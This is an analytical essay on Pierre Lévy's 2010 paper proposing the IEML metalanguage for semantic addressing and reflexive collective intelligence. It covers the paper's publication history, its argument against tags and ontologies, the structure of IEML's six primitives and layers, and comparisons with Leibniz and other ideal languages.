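# Pierre Lévy's 2010 paper on social computing, reflexive collective intelligence and the IEML language

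## The paper, its author and the Web it was written for

*From social computing to reflexive collective intelligence* is a 2010 paper by the philosopher Pierre Lévy, then a professor of communication at the University of Ottawa. Lévy proposes an artificial language, the Information Economy MetaLanguage (IEML), for writing concepts so that a computer can work out the relations between them. IEML expressions would underlie the labels that people attach to things online, so that an English label and a Korean one could share a single meaning. More broadly, he hopes that a community whose knowledge is labelled this way could look at a representation of its own thinking and adjust in response. He calls this reflexive, or self-referential, collective intelligence.

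The subtitle, *The IEML research program*, aptly calls the work a program. In the abstract, Lévy proposes to explain the language's philosophical relevance, set out its syntax and semantics, and consider what it might do for collective intelligence in cyberspace. He announces no experiments or user trials. He does commit to IEML being a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize its expressions.

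### Publication

The paper fills pages 71 to 94 of *Information Sciences*, volume 180, issue 1, a special issue on collective intelligence edited by Epaminondas Kapetanios and Georgia Koutrika. Elsevier, the publisher, put the paper online in 2009. The printed issue is dated 2 January 2010, according to the curriculum vitae on the website of INTLEKT, a company Lévy founded. A preprint was circulating by the spring of 2009, when Meichel (2009) linked to it and copied about a page of extracts in *IEML*, a French blog post of 13 April.

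Lévy also wrote a companion piece, "Toward a Self-referential Collective Intelligence: Some Philosophical Background of the IEML Research Program", for the proceedings of a computing conference in Wrocław, Poland, in October 2009. The two abstracts begin with the same sentences but end differently. In the conference paper, Lévy discusses the role of media and symbol systems in human cognition, his hope for a scientific revolution in the humanities, and the leap that collective intelligence might make if it could see itself in "the mirror of cyberspace". The journal paper gives the full account of how the language works and is longer, at 24 pages against 14. A French chapter with nearly the same title as the journal paper was published in 2010 and is fifty pages long.

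### Lévy's work before 2010

The phrase "collective intelligence" in the title goes back to Lévy's book of that name, published in French in 1994 and in English in 1997, before Wikipedia existed. In *The Philosophical Concept of Algorithmic Intelligence*, Lévy (2014) looked back on the book as a vision of how culture and society might evolve to make the best use of digital communication. Much of the book concerns people's skills. In a passage that Nielsen (2010) reproduces in *“Collective Intelligence”, by Pierre Levy*, Lévy argues that a society has to recognize skills in all their diversity before it can identify them, and identify them before it can mobilize them. He pictures scattered communities meeting in "a mobile landscape of signification". He also prophesies that "we have a rendezvous with the over-language." The over-language was little more than a figure of speech in 1994, and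 IEML is Lévy's attempt to build it.

The idea is older than the book. Lévy (2006), in *IEML*, the French text that introduced the language to the public, dates it to the late 1980s. He wanted an intellectual tool that would link all possible concepts in one network that could be computed on, without privileging any of them. Some of this was already present in *L'idéographie dynamique* (1991), a book about a writing system of interactive icons on a computer screen. Lévy later explained that the icons would represent mental models, whereas the alphabet represents sounds. Then came the "knowledge trees" of 1992, a computer system that he and Michel Authier invented to display what the members of a group know between them. EduTech Wiki's *Collective intelligence* lists a program based on the trees, sold by the company Trivium. For some fifteen years Lévy also used icons to develop the future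 IEML, so that the languages he spoke would influence it as little as possible. He switched to Latin letters only in the last months, to make it easier to type.

The Canada Research Chair in Collective Intelligence at Ottawa, which Lévy held from 2002 to 2016, gave him the time to develop IEML. By his own account, he worked on the plans for the language full time between 2002 and 2006. The chair also funded the project, as Lévy records on a later page about its tools. Lévy (2006), in *Un programme de recherche pour l’économie de l’information*, credits two other Canadian public funders, the Canada Foundation for Innovation and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

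The project's website opened in May 2006 with a small public dictionary. Lévy puts it at a few hundred lexical units in one place, and elsewhere says that a little over a thousand of the language's 240 million possible word-like units had been described. The tools for editing and automatic indexing were prototypes or plans. He wrote that IEML was only a research program for the time being, and that its success would depend on laboratories, governments and companies joining in. In 2007, Lévy reported in *Opening the semantic space in the service of collective intelligence* that the dictionary had become a multilingual wiki, and invited translators, subject specialists and the managers of existing classifications to extend it.

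Lévy's aim shifted somewhat before the paper was published. In September 2006 he wanted first to build an open-source search engine that would search by concept, and then to have researchers in the humanities and social sciences use it for a coordinated exploration of online documents. The reflexive consciousness of collective intelligence was a theme for the conclusion. In the passages that Meichel copied from the April 2009 preprint, a symbolic framework for tools of self-observation had become "the highest goal of the IEML research program", and the published paper has reflexive collective intelligence in its title.

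### Social computing and the Web of data

The other half of the title refers to social computing, online activity in which many users create, label, link and rank shared content. For example, someone might post a photograph of a beach in Thailand on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where a stranger planning a holiday finds it. Much of the Web worked this way by the time of Lévy's paper. L3D Wiki's *2.0 Meeting* (2009), a set of University of Colorado notes from that July, reports that Wikipedia had more than ten million articles in 250 languages and YouTube had ten billion video views a month.

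The stranger finds the photograph because of its tags. A tag is a label that a user attaches to an online item to say what it is about, perhaps "beach" and "Thailand" here. Users choose whatever words they like, which makes tagging quick but also causes most of its problems. One person writes "art" where another writes "arts" or "art museum", and unless the site merges the three, a search for one misses the others. A single word can also have several meanings. "Paris" is a city in France, a town in Texas and another in Ohio, and Gruber (2007), in *Collective Knowledge Systems*, complained that a search for the word also brought up many pages about a celebrity heiress. Tags also depend on language, so a French visitor who searches for "plage" will not find the photograph. Lévy lists much the same defects for words in general, and adds that their meanings change with context and point of view.

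Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who worked on ontologies, also noticed that sites process tags differently. Some remove spaces or ignore capitals, and some reduce words to their stems. A single Flickr picture can also have several web addresses. As a result, two people may tag the same picture with the same word and still leave records that do not match.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, had hoped that machines would do some of this work. van den Heuvel (2009), in *Web 2.0 and the Semantic Web in Research from a Historical Perspective*, describes the two parts of his dream. People would first collaborate in a shared information space, and computers would then analyze all the data on the Web. Social computing roughly corresponds to the first part. The second became the Web of data, also known as the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data in standard formats that machines can link.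 An ordinary web page contains the letters P-a-r-i-s, and the reader has to work out what they refer to. In the Web of data, the page would point to a record for Paris that identifies it as a city, so a program could look up its maps and restaurants without guessing from the letters.

To do this, a program needs some definition of what a city is, which an ontology can provide. In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. A very small one for travel might contain the concepts city, state and country and the relation "lies in". If San Francisco lies in California, a program can file a blog post about San Francisco under "best of California" even if the post never names the state. RealTravel, a travel site that Gruber describes at length, grouped its users' posts in roughly this way.

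Inside a single system this works well. But people build ontologies separately, for their own purposes, and the results do not fit together. In one of Gruber's examples, one database stores a city as a point on the map and another stores it as an area with a boundary, which matters to anyone who wants to combine the two to study how a disease spreads. Lévy thinks the problem goes deeper than data formats, because most ontologies are hierarchies, and where a concept goes in a hierarchy depends on the practice of a field or on a philosophical and cultural choice. Two well-known projects, Cyc and SUMO, were attempts to put a very general "upper" ontology on top of all the local ones. Lévy objects that there are several upper ontologies, and each one also embodies somebody's choices.

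Lévy's second objection is that even the Web of data's own formats name concepts with words or abbreviations from natural languages, with all the defects of words. As stated, this seems too strong, because an identifier in the Web of data is not ambiguous in the way a tag is. Gruber notes that if a system points to the same record for Paris from a hundred pages, all hundred refer to the same city. The objection still holds in part, because the identifier is an arbitrary code. A program cannot work out from the code alone what Paris is, or whether the Paris in someone else's database is the same place.

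Lévy expected people to write IEML expressions inside the Semantic Web's formats, not to replace those formats, and his 2010 abstract describes the program as compatible with the major standards of the Web of data. But his approach differed from Gruber's. Gruber's article includes a project, TagCommons, whose members wanted to connect different sites' tagging systems through mappings and deliberately avoided making the systems alike. Lévy wanted a single coordinate system that everybody's concepts could refer to, whichever ontology they came from.

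### "Collective" and "collected" intelligence

They also disagreed about what to call the social Web. Gruber accepted collective intelligence as a scientific and social goal, and thought the Internet offered the best chance of reaching it in his lifetime, but he called the social Web of 2007 only "collected intelligence". He thought Flickr and YouTube were valuable because they gathered many contributions in one place. Those contributions could show which tags were popular, but popularity doesn't measure truth. For Gruber, a system would deserve the word "collective" only if it produced what he calls emergent knowledge, meaning answers or discoveries that are computed from the contributions but not found in any of them.

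Gruber's example is RealTravel's recommendation engine. The program sorted travel blogs and their authors into clusters, asked a user about age, family and interests, and matched the answers against the clusters. When Gruber tried it, it recommended the Galápagos Islands, followed by two places he had already visited, and he was impressed. One user's good experience is weak evidence for a new level of understanding, but the example makes clear what he was asking for.

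Lévy defines collective intelligence broadly, as a self-sustaining interplay of cognitive functions, such as perception, memory, learning and communication, at the scale of a community. He does not use "intelligence" to mean the opposite of stupidity. On this definition, any human community has some collective intelligence, with or without computers, including the people who write Wikipedia. Lévy describes the social Web as an exploration of the forms of collective intelligence that the Web makes possible.

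Part of the disagreement is verbal. Lévy was hardly more impressed by the social Web than Gruber was; he saw it as a cultural and social maturing of the Web rather than a major epistemological leap. Their real difference was over what it lacked. Gruber wanted results that no contributor had supplied, while Lévy wanted the community to be able to observe its own activity. A recommendation engine does not obviously help with that, since it can recommend the Galápagos to a traveler without showing travelers how they think about travel as a group.

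Gruber's criterion is the easier one to check, and RealTravel's designers had partly met it with simple methods. Gruber reports that they did not need semantic search or taxonomic categorization, because most of the useful inferences in travel concern who, where, when and why. He quotes the slogan "a little semantics goes a long way". If a little structure, chosen for one purpose, is enough to get new knowledge out of a crowd, Lévy needs a separate argument that self-observation requires a universal language of concepts.

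## Why Lévy thinks collective intelligence needs a shared map of meaning

Lévy does have an argument for this, though he spread it over several texts. In the passages of the April 2009 preprint that Meichel copied, he begins with the state of the world's digital memory and arrives at the need for self-observation. The last step, from self-observation to a common code, is clearest in *Opening the semantic space*, which Lévy published in 2007. Put together and numbered, the premises are:

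1. Humanity now has, for the first time, one interconnected digital memory, and machines can read and transform its contents.
2. What people get out of this memory depends on how well they can categorize its contents together.
3. Natural languages and older notations do not suit categorization on this scale, because nobody designed them for automatic processing.
4. The main obstacle to the next advance in collective intelligence is that it has no systematic awareness of itself.
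5. Collective intelligence can observe itself only with a common semantic coordinate system, meaning a scheme that gives each concept its own address, from which a program can compute its relations to other concepts.

It follows that somebody should build such a system. Lévy proposes IEML, but the argument would support any language with the same properties, as he conceded in 2006. He is also open about some of the uncertainty in the preprint, where he calls the third premise his main hypothesis and introduces the fourth with "in my judgement".

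### What "reflexive" means

Reflexive collective intelligence requires a loop in which a group observes a representation of its own activity and adjusts to it. The members search, write and classify, a program turns the traces into a picture, and the members look at it and change something. Lévy (2015), in *The Emergence of Reflexive Collective Intelligence*, describes communities that are both the subjects and the objects of knowledge. Lévy (2011), in *The Semantic Sphere 1*, his book-length account of the program, rejects the idea of a conscious Internet. In his view, only living people can be conscious, and the machines would serve as their mirror.

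In the 2011 book, Lévy also requires that the picture at least map "the relationships between meanings". Without this requirement, a list of popular tags would seem to fit the definition, because some users start to use a tag when they see that it is popular. He gives two examples that fail the requirement. One is a well-known image of the Internet by Barrett Lyon, which shows the structure of the network but not what people send over it. If the nodes had names, the image might give some idea of who sends how much to whom. The other is the statistics that search engines publish on the popularity of words over time. These count words in particular languages, so interest in "dog" and interest in "chien" are counted separately.

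A search engine that counts links ranks pages partly by what people have linked to, so its rankings contain some information about a group's behavior. But Lévy complained in 2011 that search companies kept their algorithms secret and did not let users sort results by their own criteria. A group could see the ranking without learning what in its own behavior had produced it.

Popularity counts can be part of a loop, and a group may usefully adjust to them, but they fall short of Lévy's standard because they do not show how the group's concepts relate to each other. The fifth premise depends on this stricter standard, because semantic coordinates would be unnecessary if a looser kind of self-observation were enough.

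### Requirements and goals

In the 2007 article, Lévy sets three requirements for the coordinate system. One is that each distinct concept should have exactly one address. Several documents can share an address, and two groups can give the same document different addresses. People can still disagree about what a text means, but Lévy wants their disagreement to appear as a difference in how they use the addresses, which a program can find, rather than as an ambiguity hidden inside a word.

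The system should also be open to every concept and relation between concepts, from any culture, without privileging any. People should be able to express rival ontologies in it, and a program should be able to measure how close two ontologies are without treating either as the standard.

Finally, the addresses should support mathematically defined operations that a program can carry out. These include finding what two concepts have in common, ranking concepts, measuring the distance between them, drawing logical inferences, and rotating them in "semantic space", the set of all concepts that the system can address. Such operations are possible only if the address itself carries information about the concept. Lévy compares these addresses with written numbers. A program can work out from the position of the 3 in 305 that it stands for three hundreds, but it can't work out anything about dogs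 from the letters of "dog", because letters stand for sounds.

Lévy acknowledges that openness and computability are usually incompatible. People can express almost anything in a natural language, but programs cannot reason with it as they can with a formal ontology, which covers only a limited field. Whether IEML combines the two qualities depends on how it builds its addresses.

The passages in Meichel from Lévy's 2009 preprint list three goals for the system besides semantic interoperability, which means that systems with different languages or classifications can exchange data without losing its meaning. The three are a consistent and transparent addressing system, a notation of meaning that uses the computing power and storage of cyberspace, and a tool with which collective intelligence can observe itself. Lévy calls the goals interdependent.

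A library might want the addresses and the notation but have no interest in observing itself, so the goals seem separable. But Lévy wrote in 2007 that a similar set of problems (interoperability, the management of knowledge in organizations and the scientific study of collective intelligence) would have to be solved together, and that separate attempts could lead only to partial results or failure. He offers little support for this claim. RealTravel's recommendations were a partial result, yet they seem to have been what its users wanted.

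### A fourth layer of addresses

Lévy's most concrete argument for concept addresses is historical, and he makes it in 2007, 2011 and 2015. In the computers of the 1950s, every bit of stored information needed an address so that a program could find it again, but these addresses worked only inside the machine. In the 1980s the Internet protocol gave each server an address that worked everywhere, so computers could exchange data across the network. In the 1990s the Web did the same for pages, so anyone could link to any document. Each layer relies on the ones before it, and each led to new activities, from virtual communities in the 1980s to a global multimedia public sphere after 1995. A fourth layer would give addresses to concepts, and the Web would still be needed to locate documents.

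The comparison is attractive partly because the earlier addresses imposed few constraints. A web address, for example, does not restrict what the page can contain. Lévy promised the same freedom in his 2015 talk, saying that people would share a code but categorize their data however they liked.

The argument is less convincing when applied to meaning. Network equipment can test a server's address by sending a message to it, but it can't test whether a concept's address is correct, because that depends on people agreeing that it fits. The Web's designers also deliberately made its addresses opaque, so that a program can't get any information about a page's content from its address. Berners-Lee thinks they should stay that way. Lévy wants addresses that a program can interpret, so his fourth layer would abandon a principle on which the third was built. In the 2011 book, he calls this his fundamental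 disagreement with Berners-Lee.

He also compares semantic coordinates with meridians and parallels, which are also conventions and are useful because everybody shares them. Ancient geographers conceived the grid, but navigators began to use it only around 1500, and it became effectively universal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Time zones followed at the beginning of the twentieth, when railways and shipping made them essential. Lévy concludes that people normally create new coordinate systems when they begin to act together in new spaces. He adds that the meridians spread partly because of European printing and imperialism, not only because they were useful.

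### An example with two groups

Suppose two groups of schoolteachers, one in Bristol and one in Lyon, tag the same three online reports about school gardens. The French word *expérience* can mean "experiment" or "experience", and *autonomie* here means self-sufficiency.

| Report | Tag in Bristol | Tag in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils grow beans under different lamps and compare them | experiment | expérience |
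| A teacher looks back on ten years of gardening with pupils | experience | expérience |
| A garden supplies the school canteen | food | autonomie |

Even with plain tags, a program can detect which ones appear on the same report, but it can't distinguish a translation from a difference of opinion. Judging only by which tags appear together, *autonomie* is as likely to be the French for "food" as *expérience* is to be the French for "experiment". If the site ignores accents, the program will also find that the groups agree about the second report and disagree about the first, when they agree about both.

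Now suppose each group has an ontology, and a bilingual teacher maps one to the other. The French ontology distinguishes *expérience scientifique* from *expérience vécue* ("lived experience"), and the teacher matches these with "experiment" and "experience". She links *autonomie* to "food" as a related concept, not a translation. The groups can now see that they agree about two reports and view the third differently. For two groups, this is most of what Lévy wants. But they can learn only what the teacher wrote down, so they cannot tell how closely food and self-sufficiency are related, or in what respect.

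With a common code, each group would write its own tags as addresses, and nobody would have to compare the two vocabularies. Lyon would need separate addresses for the first two reports, matching Bristol's. The addresses for the canteen report would differ, and a program could compute how. Lyon's might contain the parts that make up "food" plus others for production and independence. Each group could read the result in its own language, since Lévy expected programs to translate any coded tag into every language in the IEML dictionary. Over several hundred reports, the teachers in Bristol might notice that they always describe gardens in terms of diet while Lyon's describe them in terms of politics. If they then started looking for what they had missed, their collective intelligence would be reflexive in Lévy's sense.

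All this depends on people choosing addresses carefully. If a hurried teacher in Lyon gives the bean report the address for "experience," the program will show a disagreement that does not exist.

### The digital memory and the languages in it

The first premise is easy to accept as a statement about technology, but the word "shared" overstates how much access people have. In 2011 Lévy himself wrote that commercial search engines indexed about 25% of the Web's documents, and he complained that a few large companies controlled the information that users produced together. A common code would not open those companies' databases, even if the code were public, as he wanted. His planned open-source search engine could search only the data it had access to. He does not seem to have an answer to this problem.

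The strength of the second premise depends on what people want from the memory. They often need no categories to find a document, because a search engine can match strings of letters and count links. Lévy replies that this bypasses the problem of meaning, because letters represent sounds and a link points to a page without classifying it. He is right, but users still found their pages. The premise is stronger when people want to compare how different communities understand a subject, as the teachers were doing.

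Lévy supports the third premise with a good analogy. Trying to organize the Web with natural languages and older classifications is, he writes, like perfecting algorithms for Roman numerals instead of looking for a better way to write numbers. But people already agreed on the relations between numbers. Twelve times twelve is 144 in any notation, and the new numerals only made it easier to work out. People have no comparable agreement on the relations between concepts. Lévy partly accepts this, since he says that any new language for concepts must rest on a hypothesis about how the world of symbols is structured. He thinks every scientific language rests on such a hypothesis, and he may be right, but then the hypothesis needs testing. Language models have since weakened the premise in another way, by processing ordinary text directly, although Lévy maintains that symbolic models are still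 needed because they make knowledge explicit and explainable.

### Self-awareness as the main obstacle

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence. Lévy's historical evidence is that writing, the alphabet and printing each made new kinds of knowledge possible, sometimes after several generations. This supports the idea that new symbol systems matter, but it doesn't show that the one now missing is a system for self-observation.

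Lévy cites a more relevant source, Seymour Papert's *Mindstorms* (1980), a book on children and computers. In Lévy's summary, a child who writes a program and watches it run sees an explicit image of his or her own thinking and can improve it. In 2014, Lévy similarly wrote that dancers can perfect their movements only by seeing them in a mirror, although dancers also have teachers. Both examples concern individuals. A group that receives a picture of its own thinking still has to agree on what the picture means and what to do about it, and its members may have opposing interests.

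Other obstacles are at least as plausible as missing self-awareness, including the corporate control that Lévy himself describes. In 2006, three years before the preprint, he instead traced the problems of digital memory to the lack of a universal system of semantic addresses. He hypothesized that such a system would multiply the power of search tools, and he proposed IEML as the means of testing this. One could build the search engine and compare it with others. The claim about self-awareness is harder to check. A fair trial might give maps of this kind to some communities and not to others, and see which solved their problems better, but Lévy offers no such comparison.

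### Mappings in place of a common code

The garden example suggests that mappings between vocabularies can achieve a lot. This is close to a rival to Lévy's program that O'Hara and Hall describe in *The Semantic Web*, in which people use ontologies to query and combine data from scattered sources in different formats. Lévy objects that separate ontologies do not fit together, even under an upper ontology.

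He could also argue that a common code reduces the number of mappings. If every pair of groups needs its own mapping, ten groups need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. With a common code, each of the hundred groups would code its vocabulary once. But the groups could get the same reduction by mapping their vocabularies to any one ontology they chose as a hub. IEML's remaining advantage would be the ability to compute relations between concepts that no person has ever compared. In 2015 Lévy said that this was still impossible, "except for some approximative statistical and logical methods". That exception is large, because the teachers in Bristol and Lyon have little reason to learn an exact code if an approximate distance is good enough for them.

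A common set of categories also need not be universal. A town that wants to study its own debates can use categories that nobody else shares, so the fifth premise is too strong for a single community that wants to understand itself better. Lévy's argument for universality is about comparison and the accumulation of knowledge. In the 2011 book, he argues that chemists everywhere work with the same elements, whereas sociologists cannot even agree on what their discipline has discovered. A science of all human communities does seem to need some common scheme.

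### The work of coding

People also have to write the codes. In the 2007 article, Lévy accepts that no program can deduce what the basic expressions of IEML mean in English or French, so people have to settle this by convention. He made the first translations himself, mostly in the humanities, his specialty. He thought that once a dictionary existed, programmers could use it to build automatic indexers. By 2018, Lévy let only specialists edit the dictionary, but anyone could add tags to a library. In *IEML Research Program in 2019*, Lévy (2019) again expects users to create their own lexicons and index their own data with them.

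Ordinary users would not have to learn the code. In the 2015 talk, Lévy has them work in their own languages, with automatic translation. But someone in Lyon would still have to decide which kind of *expérience* the bean report is about. Tagging, by contrast, spread because it requires almost no thought. Lévy does not estimate how long coding would take or how often two people would choose the same address for the same idea. Without reasonable agreement, the map would show mistakes as well as differences in thinking.

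### The designer's categories

Like Lévy, Bénel (2014) criticizes the choices built into ontologies. In *Web ontologies*, he says he thinks Web ontologies in general contain answers to questions about being and truth. A similar criticism could apply to IEML, which is largely the work of one philosopher.

In 2011 Lévy answered that the rules and dictionary of IEML were conventions, and he did not claim they were absolute or objective. They fixed the meaning of an expression, but users could apply it to any data they liked. People could use the language to state a thesis or its opposite, much as enemy armies use the same geographic coordinates. Others could also build "dialects" on the same syntax, with their own dictionaries and rules, although only his existed at the time.

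This is a fair reply to the charge that IEML would force its users to hold certain opinions, but it works less well for the distances between concepts. Two armies that disagree about how far apart two hills are can go and measure. If the designer of a language of concepts places "self-sufficiency" near "food" and far from "freedom", every map that a program computes from those addresses will repeat that arrangement, and there is no physical terrain to check it against. A rival dialect could arrange the concepts differently, but its users would no longer share a map with everyone else.

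## How IEML gives a concept an address

Most of Lévy's design choices in IEML are in its dictionary, and the rules for building addresses are short by comparison. He starts with a handful of symbols, combines them in threes, combines the results in threes, and repeats this a fixed number of times. He was still revising the details around the time of the 2010 paper. His 2007 article has five symbols and allows pairs as well as triples, while his 2011 book has six symbols and allows only triples.

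### The six primitives

IEML's basic symbols are called primitives. Three of them, sign (S), being (B) and thing (T), come from the theory of signs. In 2007 Lévy explained them with a Zen proverb in which a finger points to the moon and an idiot looks at the finger. The finger is a sign and the moon is a thing. Somebody has to understand the pointing to get from one to the other, and Lévy's "being" covers both this interpreter and the meaning they grasp. The letters stand for functions rather than kinds of object, so the same person can be a sign, a being or a thing in different conversations. Medieval universities taught much the same distinction as *vox*, *conceptus* and *res*.

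The primitives virtual (U) and actual (A) date from the mid-1990s. The virtual covers possibilities, problems, skills and general classes, which have no place or date, while the actual covers particular events and objects, which have both. For example, justice is virtual, and a court's decision on a certain day is actual. According to INTLEKT's *Semantic primitives*, Lévy used U for virtual because he wanted vowels for this pair and Latin does not distinguish U from V.

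Lévy added emptiness (E) last, when he was, as he put it in 2011, "obliged to reinvent zero". Once every expression had three places, a program given only two letters, say "ba", could not determine whether they occupied the first and second places, the first and third, or the second and third. E marks the unoccupied place, much as the zero in 305 shows that there are no tens.

### Roles and layers

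The three places have different roles. In his texts of 2006 and 2007, Lévy treats an expression as a path and calls the roles source, destination and translator, where the translator is a point the path passes through. By 2011 he had renamed them substance, attribute and mode. The order of the parts affects the meaning. In the 2011 book, for example, the codes for "history" and "tradition" contain the same two parts, one about society and one about memory, in opposite orders.

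The main rule is that three expressions of one layer combine into one expression of the next. In 2007 the layers had names: elements, events, relations, ideas and phrases. By 2011 Lévy numbered them from 0, the primitives themselves, to 6. If every place can hold any one of the six primitives, the numbers grow like this:

| Layer | Primitives in one expression | Possible expressions |
|---|---|---|
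| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 6³ = 216 |
| 2 | 9 | 216³ = 10,077,696 |
| 3 | 27 | about 10²¹ |

Lévy's own totals are larger because he lets each place hold a set of primitives, such as "virtual or actual". Six primitives form 63 non-empty sets, so layer 1 has 63³ = 250,047 expressions.

The word "gift", from a later version of the dictionary, is an example. INTLEKT's *The Construction of Words* builds it from two layer 1 expressions, "society" (BSE, for being, sign, emptiness) and "do" (ATE, for actual, thing, emptiness). "Society" goes in the first place, "do" in the second, and three empty symbols in the third, so the full address is BSE ATE EEE. The idea is that people strengthen a society by doing something material for each other. Putting "gift" in both the first and second places of a layer 3 expression gives "economic good", whose address has 27 symbols, most of them empty. In practice,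 people write a shorter form, in which single lower-case letters replace the common triples and a punctuation mark after each group shows its layer, so a program can restore the missing symbols.

Only a tiny fraction of the possible expressions had a meaning. In *Beyond the Semantic Web*, Lévy (2008) reported dictionary entries for more than 2,500 of them, with interpretations in several natural languages. In 2011, he wrote that the possible expressions outnumber the particles in the known universe, and concluded that IEML seemed to have enough capacity for all meanings. But the number of possible expressions does not show that the language can express all meanings. Sixty-letter strings in the Latin alphabet also outnumber the particles in the universe, and nearly all of them are meaningless.

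### A table with six cells

Six combinations have virtual or actual in the source role, sign, being or thing in the destination role, and nothing in the third role. Lévy was already using these combinations in 2006, but the meanings here come from a later dictionary table, INTLEKT's *IEML Lower-Case Letters and their Dialectics*.

| | Sign (S) | Being (B) | Thing (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virtual (U)** | USE: know | UBE: want | UTE: be able |
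| **Actual (A)** | ASE: communicate | ABE: commit | ATE: do |

A program can work out a good deal from the codes without the English words. All six begin with U or A, so they are verbs; a code that begins with S, B or T is a noun. "Know", "want" and "be able" have the same source, which groups them as things a person may have without showing them. "Know" and "communicate" have the same destination. Replacing U with A turns "know" into "communicate", "want" into "commit" and "be able" into "do". This gives the analogy that knowing is to communicating as wanting is to committing oneself.

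Reversing the first two symbols gives another set of relations. USE ("know") becomes SUE, which means "idea" in the same dictionary. ASE ("communicate") becomes SAE ("message"), and ATE ("do") becomes TAE ("body"). One code can also stand for "virtual or actual" followed by "sign, being or thing", so the program can treat the table as a single concept and identify "want" as a member without consulting a separate list.

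Some of these relations are more useful than others. In a December 2006 text, Lévy scores the primitives by how substantial they are (virtual 1, actual 2, sign 3, being 4, thing 5) and adds up the scores for each concept. "Know" gets 4 and "do" gets 7, which seems reasonable if doing is more concrete than knowing. But "want" and "communicate" both get 5, and that tie seems uninformative. "Know" and "idea" also tie, because they have the same two symbols in reverse order.

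In the same text, Lévy extends the six verbs to a table of 36 concepts by using them as both sources and destinations. He calls such a table a keyboard. A program would count how often each concept occurs in the tags of a collection of documents, treat the counts as a point in a 36-dimensional space, and measure the distance between two collections. This could show two communities how their interests differ. However, an ordinary geometric distance makes no use of the codes. Using only the six original verbs, if the teachers in Bristol tag ten reports "know" and those in Lyon tag the same ten "communicate", the distance is about 14.1. It is the same if Lyon tags them "do", although the codes for "know" and "communicate" share a symbol that "do" lacks. Any list of agreed tags would have given the same result. Lévy planned other measures of distance for the second volume of his 2011 book, so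 a better one may still be possible.

### What a regular language contributes

In the preprint passages that Meichel copied, Lévy calls IEML's syntax "essentially regular". A machine with fixed memory can recognize a regular language by reading one symbol at a time. For IEML, the machine has to track its position in the nested triples. A single sequence at layer 6 contains 3⁶ = 729 primitives, so a counter that goes up to 729 is enough to do this.

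IEML is regular because it has a fixed number of layers. This limit makes the number of valid expressions finite, and any finite set of strings is regular because a machine could in principle have a separate path for each one. If Lévy had allowed unlimited layers, valid sequences would have 1, 3, 9, 27 or more symbols, and no machine with a fixed memory could recognize them all. Regularity is not a demanding property, though. The set of all English sentences shorter than a hundred words is also regular, for the same reason.

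The practical benefit comes more from the uniform triples. In English, "old men and women" is ambiguous because "old" may or may not apply to the women. In IEML each symbol has exactly one place in the structure, so a program can check an expression and determine each part's role. Michel Biezunski and Steve Newcomb, who had worked on earlier standards for organizing information, wrote such a program for Lévy. It also converted the expressions to XML, a standard format for structured data.

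None of this ensures that the dictionary gives a code the right meaning. A parser would still accept ATE if the dictionary translated it as "sleep". In December 2006, Lévy wrote that calculations on the codes are relevant only if a symmetry between codes matches a conventional symmetry between meanings. He described much of the work of creating IEML as trying to make the two match.

How well a concept's name matches its components is partly a matter of taste. A program can break UBE down into virtual, being and emptiness, but it cannot infer "want" from them, and "hope" or "trust" might have fitted just as well. Lévy similarly acknowledged in 2011 that another interpreter would have given other names to the nine combinations in the table of basic concepts that includes "society".

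Lévy also weakened his account of how meanings combine. In May 2006, he gave it as a general rule that the meaning of a combination results from the meanings of its parts. By 2011 he accepted that some words in the dictionary were exceptions, "primary concepts, just as there are prime numbers", although he still expected a program to derive the meaning of any sentence from its words. The concession is sensible, since no natural language builds all its words from smaller meanings either. But it means that when two codes share a part, a user has to check the dictionary to find out whether that part contributes to their meanings.

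The primitives can also stand for positions in a pattern instead of their usual meanings. According to INTLEKT, sign, being and thing can represent any group of three, such as future, present and past. This flexibility helps an editor fit thousands of varied concepts into a system with six symbols. But if S means "sign" in one table and "future" in another, a program that compares the two tables will find similarities between codes whose meanings may not be similar.

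### Leibniz and other designers of ideal languages

Philosophers have wanted a language of this kind for centuries. In a letter discussed in The MIT Press Reader's *From Atoms to AI*, Descartes imagined arranging all the thoughts that can enter the human mind in an order like the natural order of numbers. Lévy's own point of reference is Leibniz, whose problem of how to make concepts calculable opens *The IEML Metalanguage*, the tenth chapter of the 2011 book.

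In 1679 Leibniz tried to represent concepts with numbers. He gave each simple concept a prime number and multiplied the primes to get compound concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", a rational animal, is 6. Anyone can check that humans are animals by confirming that 6 is divisible by 2.

Like Leibniz's numbers, an IEML code for a compound is meant to show its parts. IEML also keeps their order, which Leibniz's numbers lose because two times three equals three times two. It can therefore distinguish "know" from "idea", which combine the same parts in different orders. Leibniz's parts support a stronger inference, though. If "rational animal" is the right definition of a human, then a human is an animal and is rational. In IEML, "know" contains the symbol for sign, but it doesn't follow that knowing is a kind of sign, so the parts of an IEML word are more like hints about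 where the word belongs.

In *Ideal Language*, Laporte (2018) distinguishes ideal languages from merely universal ones, such as Latin, which was widely used because of Roman conquest and the Church, and Esperanto, whose designer wanted it to be easy to learn. An ideal language is supposed to be better because of its internal structure, which its inventor builds from first principles. IEML resembles an ideal language in this respect, but Lévy regards his categories as conventions and does not claim they are logically necessary.

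This matters for the oldest objection, Descartes's, that nobody could put all thoughts in order without first having the true philosophy. If IEML is only a convention, Lévy does not need the true philosophy, just categories that work well enough. *Semantic Computing with IEML* (INTLEKT, 2022) similarly describes building the dictionary as a search for the concepts most useful for creating further concepts, which seems the right way to put it. But because Lévy has given up the claim that IEML's categories are the correct ones, the case for IEML has to come from its use.

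Laporte raises the related objection that the search for an ideal language assumes something like Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the view that everything complex consists of a limited number of simple elements. Many concepts do not seem to break down this way. Lévy's primary concepts partly answer this objection, since he no longer requires every word to break down into the primitives. He also thinks that people can distinguish concepts only through their relations to each other, which is nearly the opposite of atomism. But a program still finds those relations by comparing codes, which are strings of primitives.

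IEML is also less expressive than natural languages. Laporte suggests that natural languages are often expressive precisely because their words are somewhat indeterminate. Lévy can reply that nobody has to use IEML for writing that needs this indeterminacy, such as poetry. In 2006 he wrote that IEML was a notation for describing documents and ideas, and that he did not intend it to replace or simulate natural languages. This reply works well for a library catalog, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement in the same text that he designed IEML to express the nuances of natural languages.

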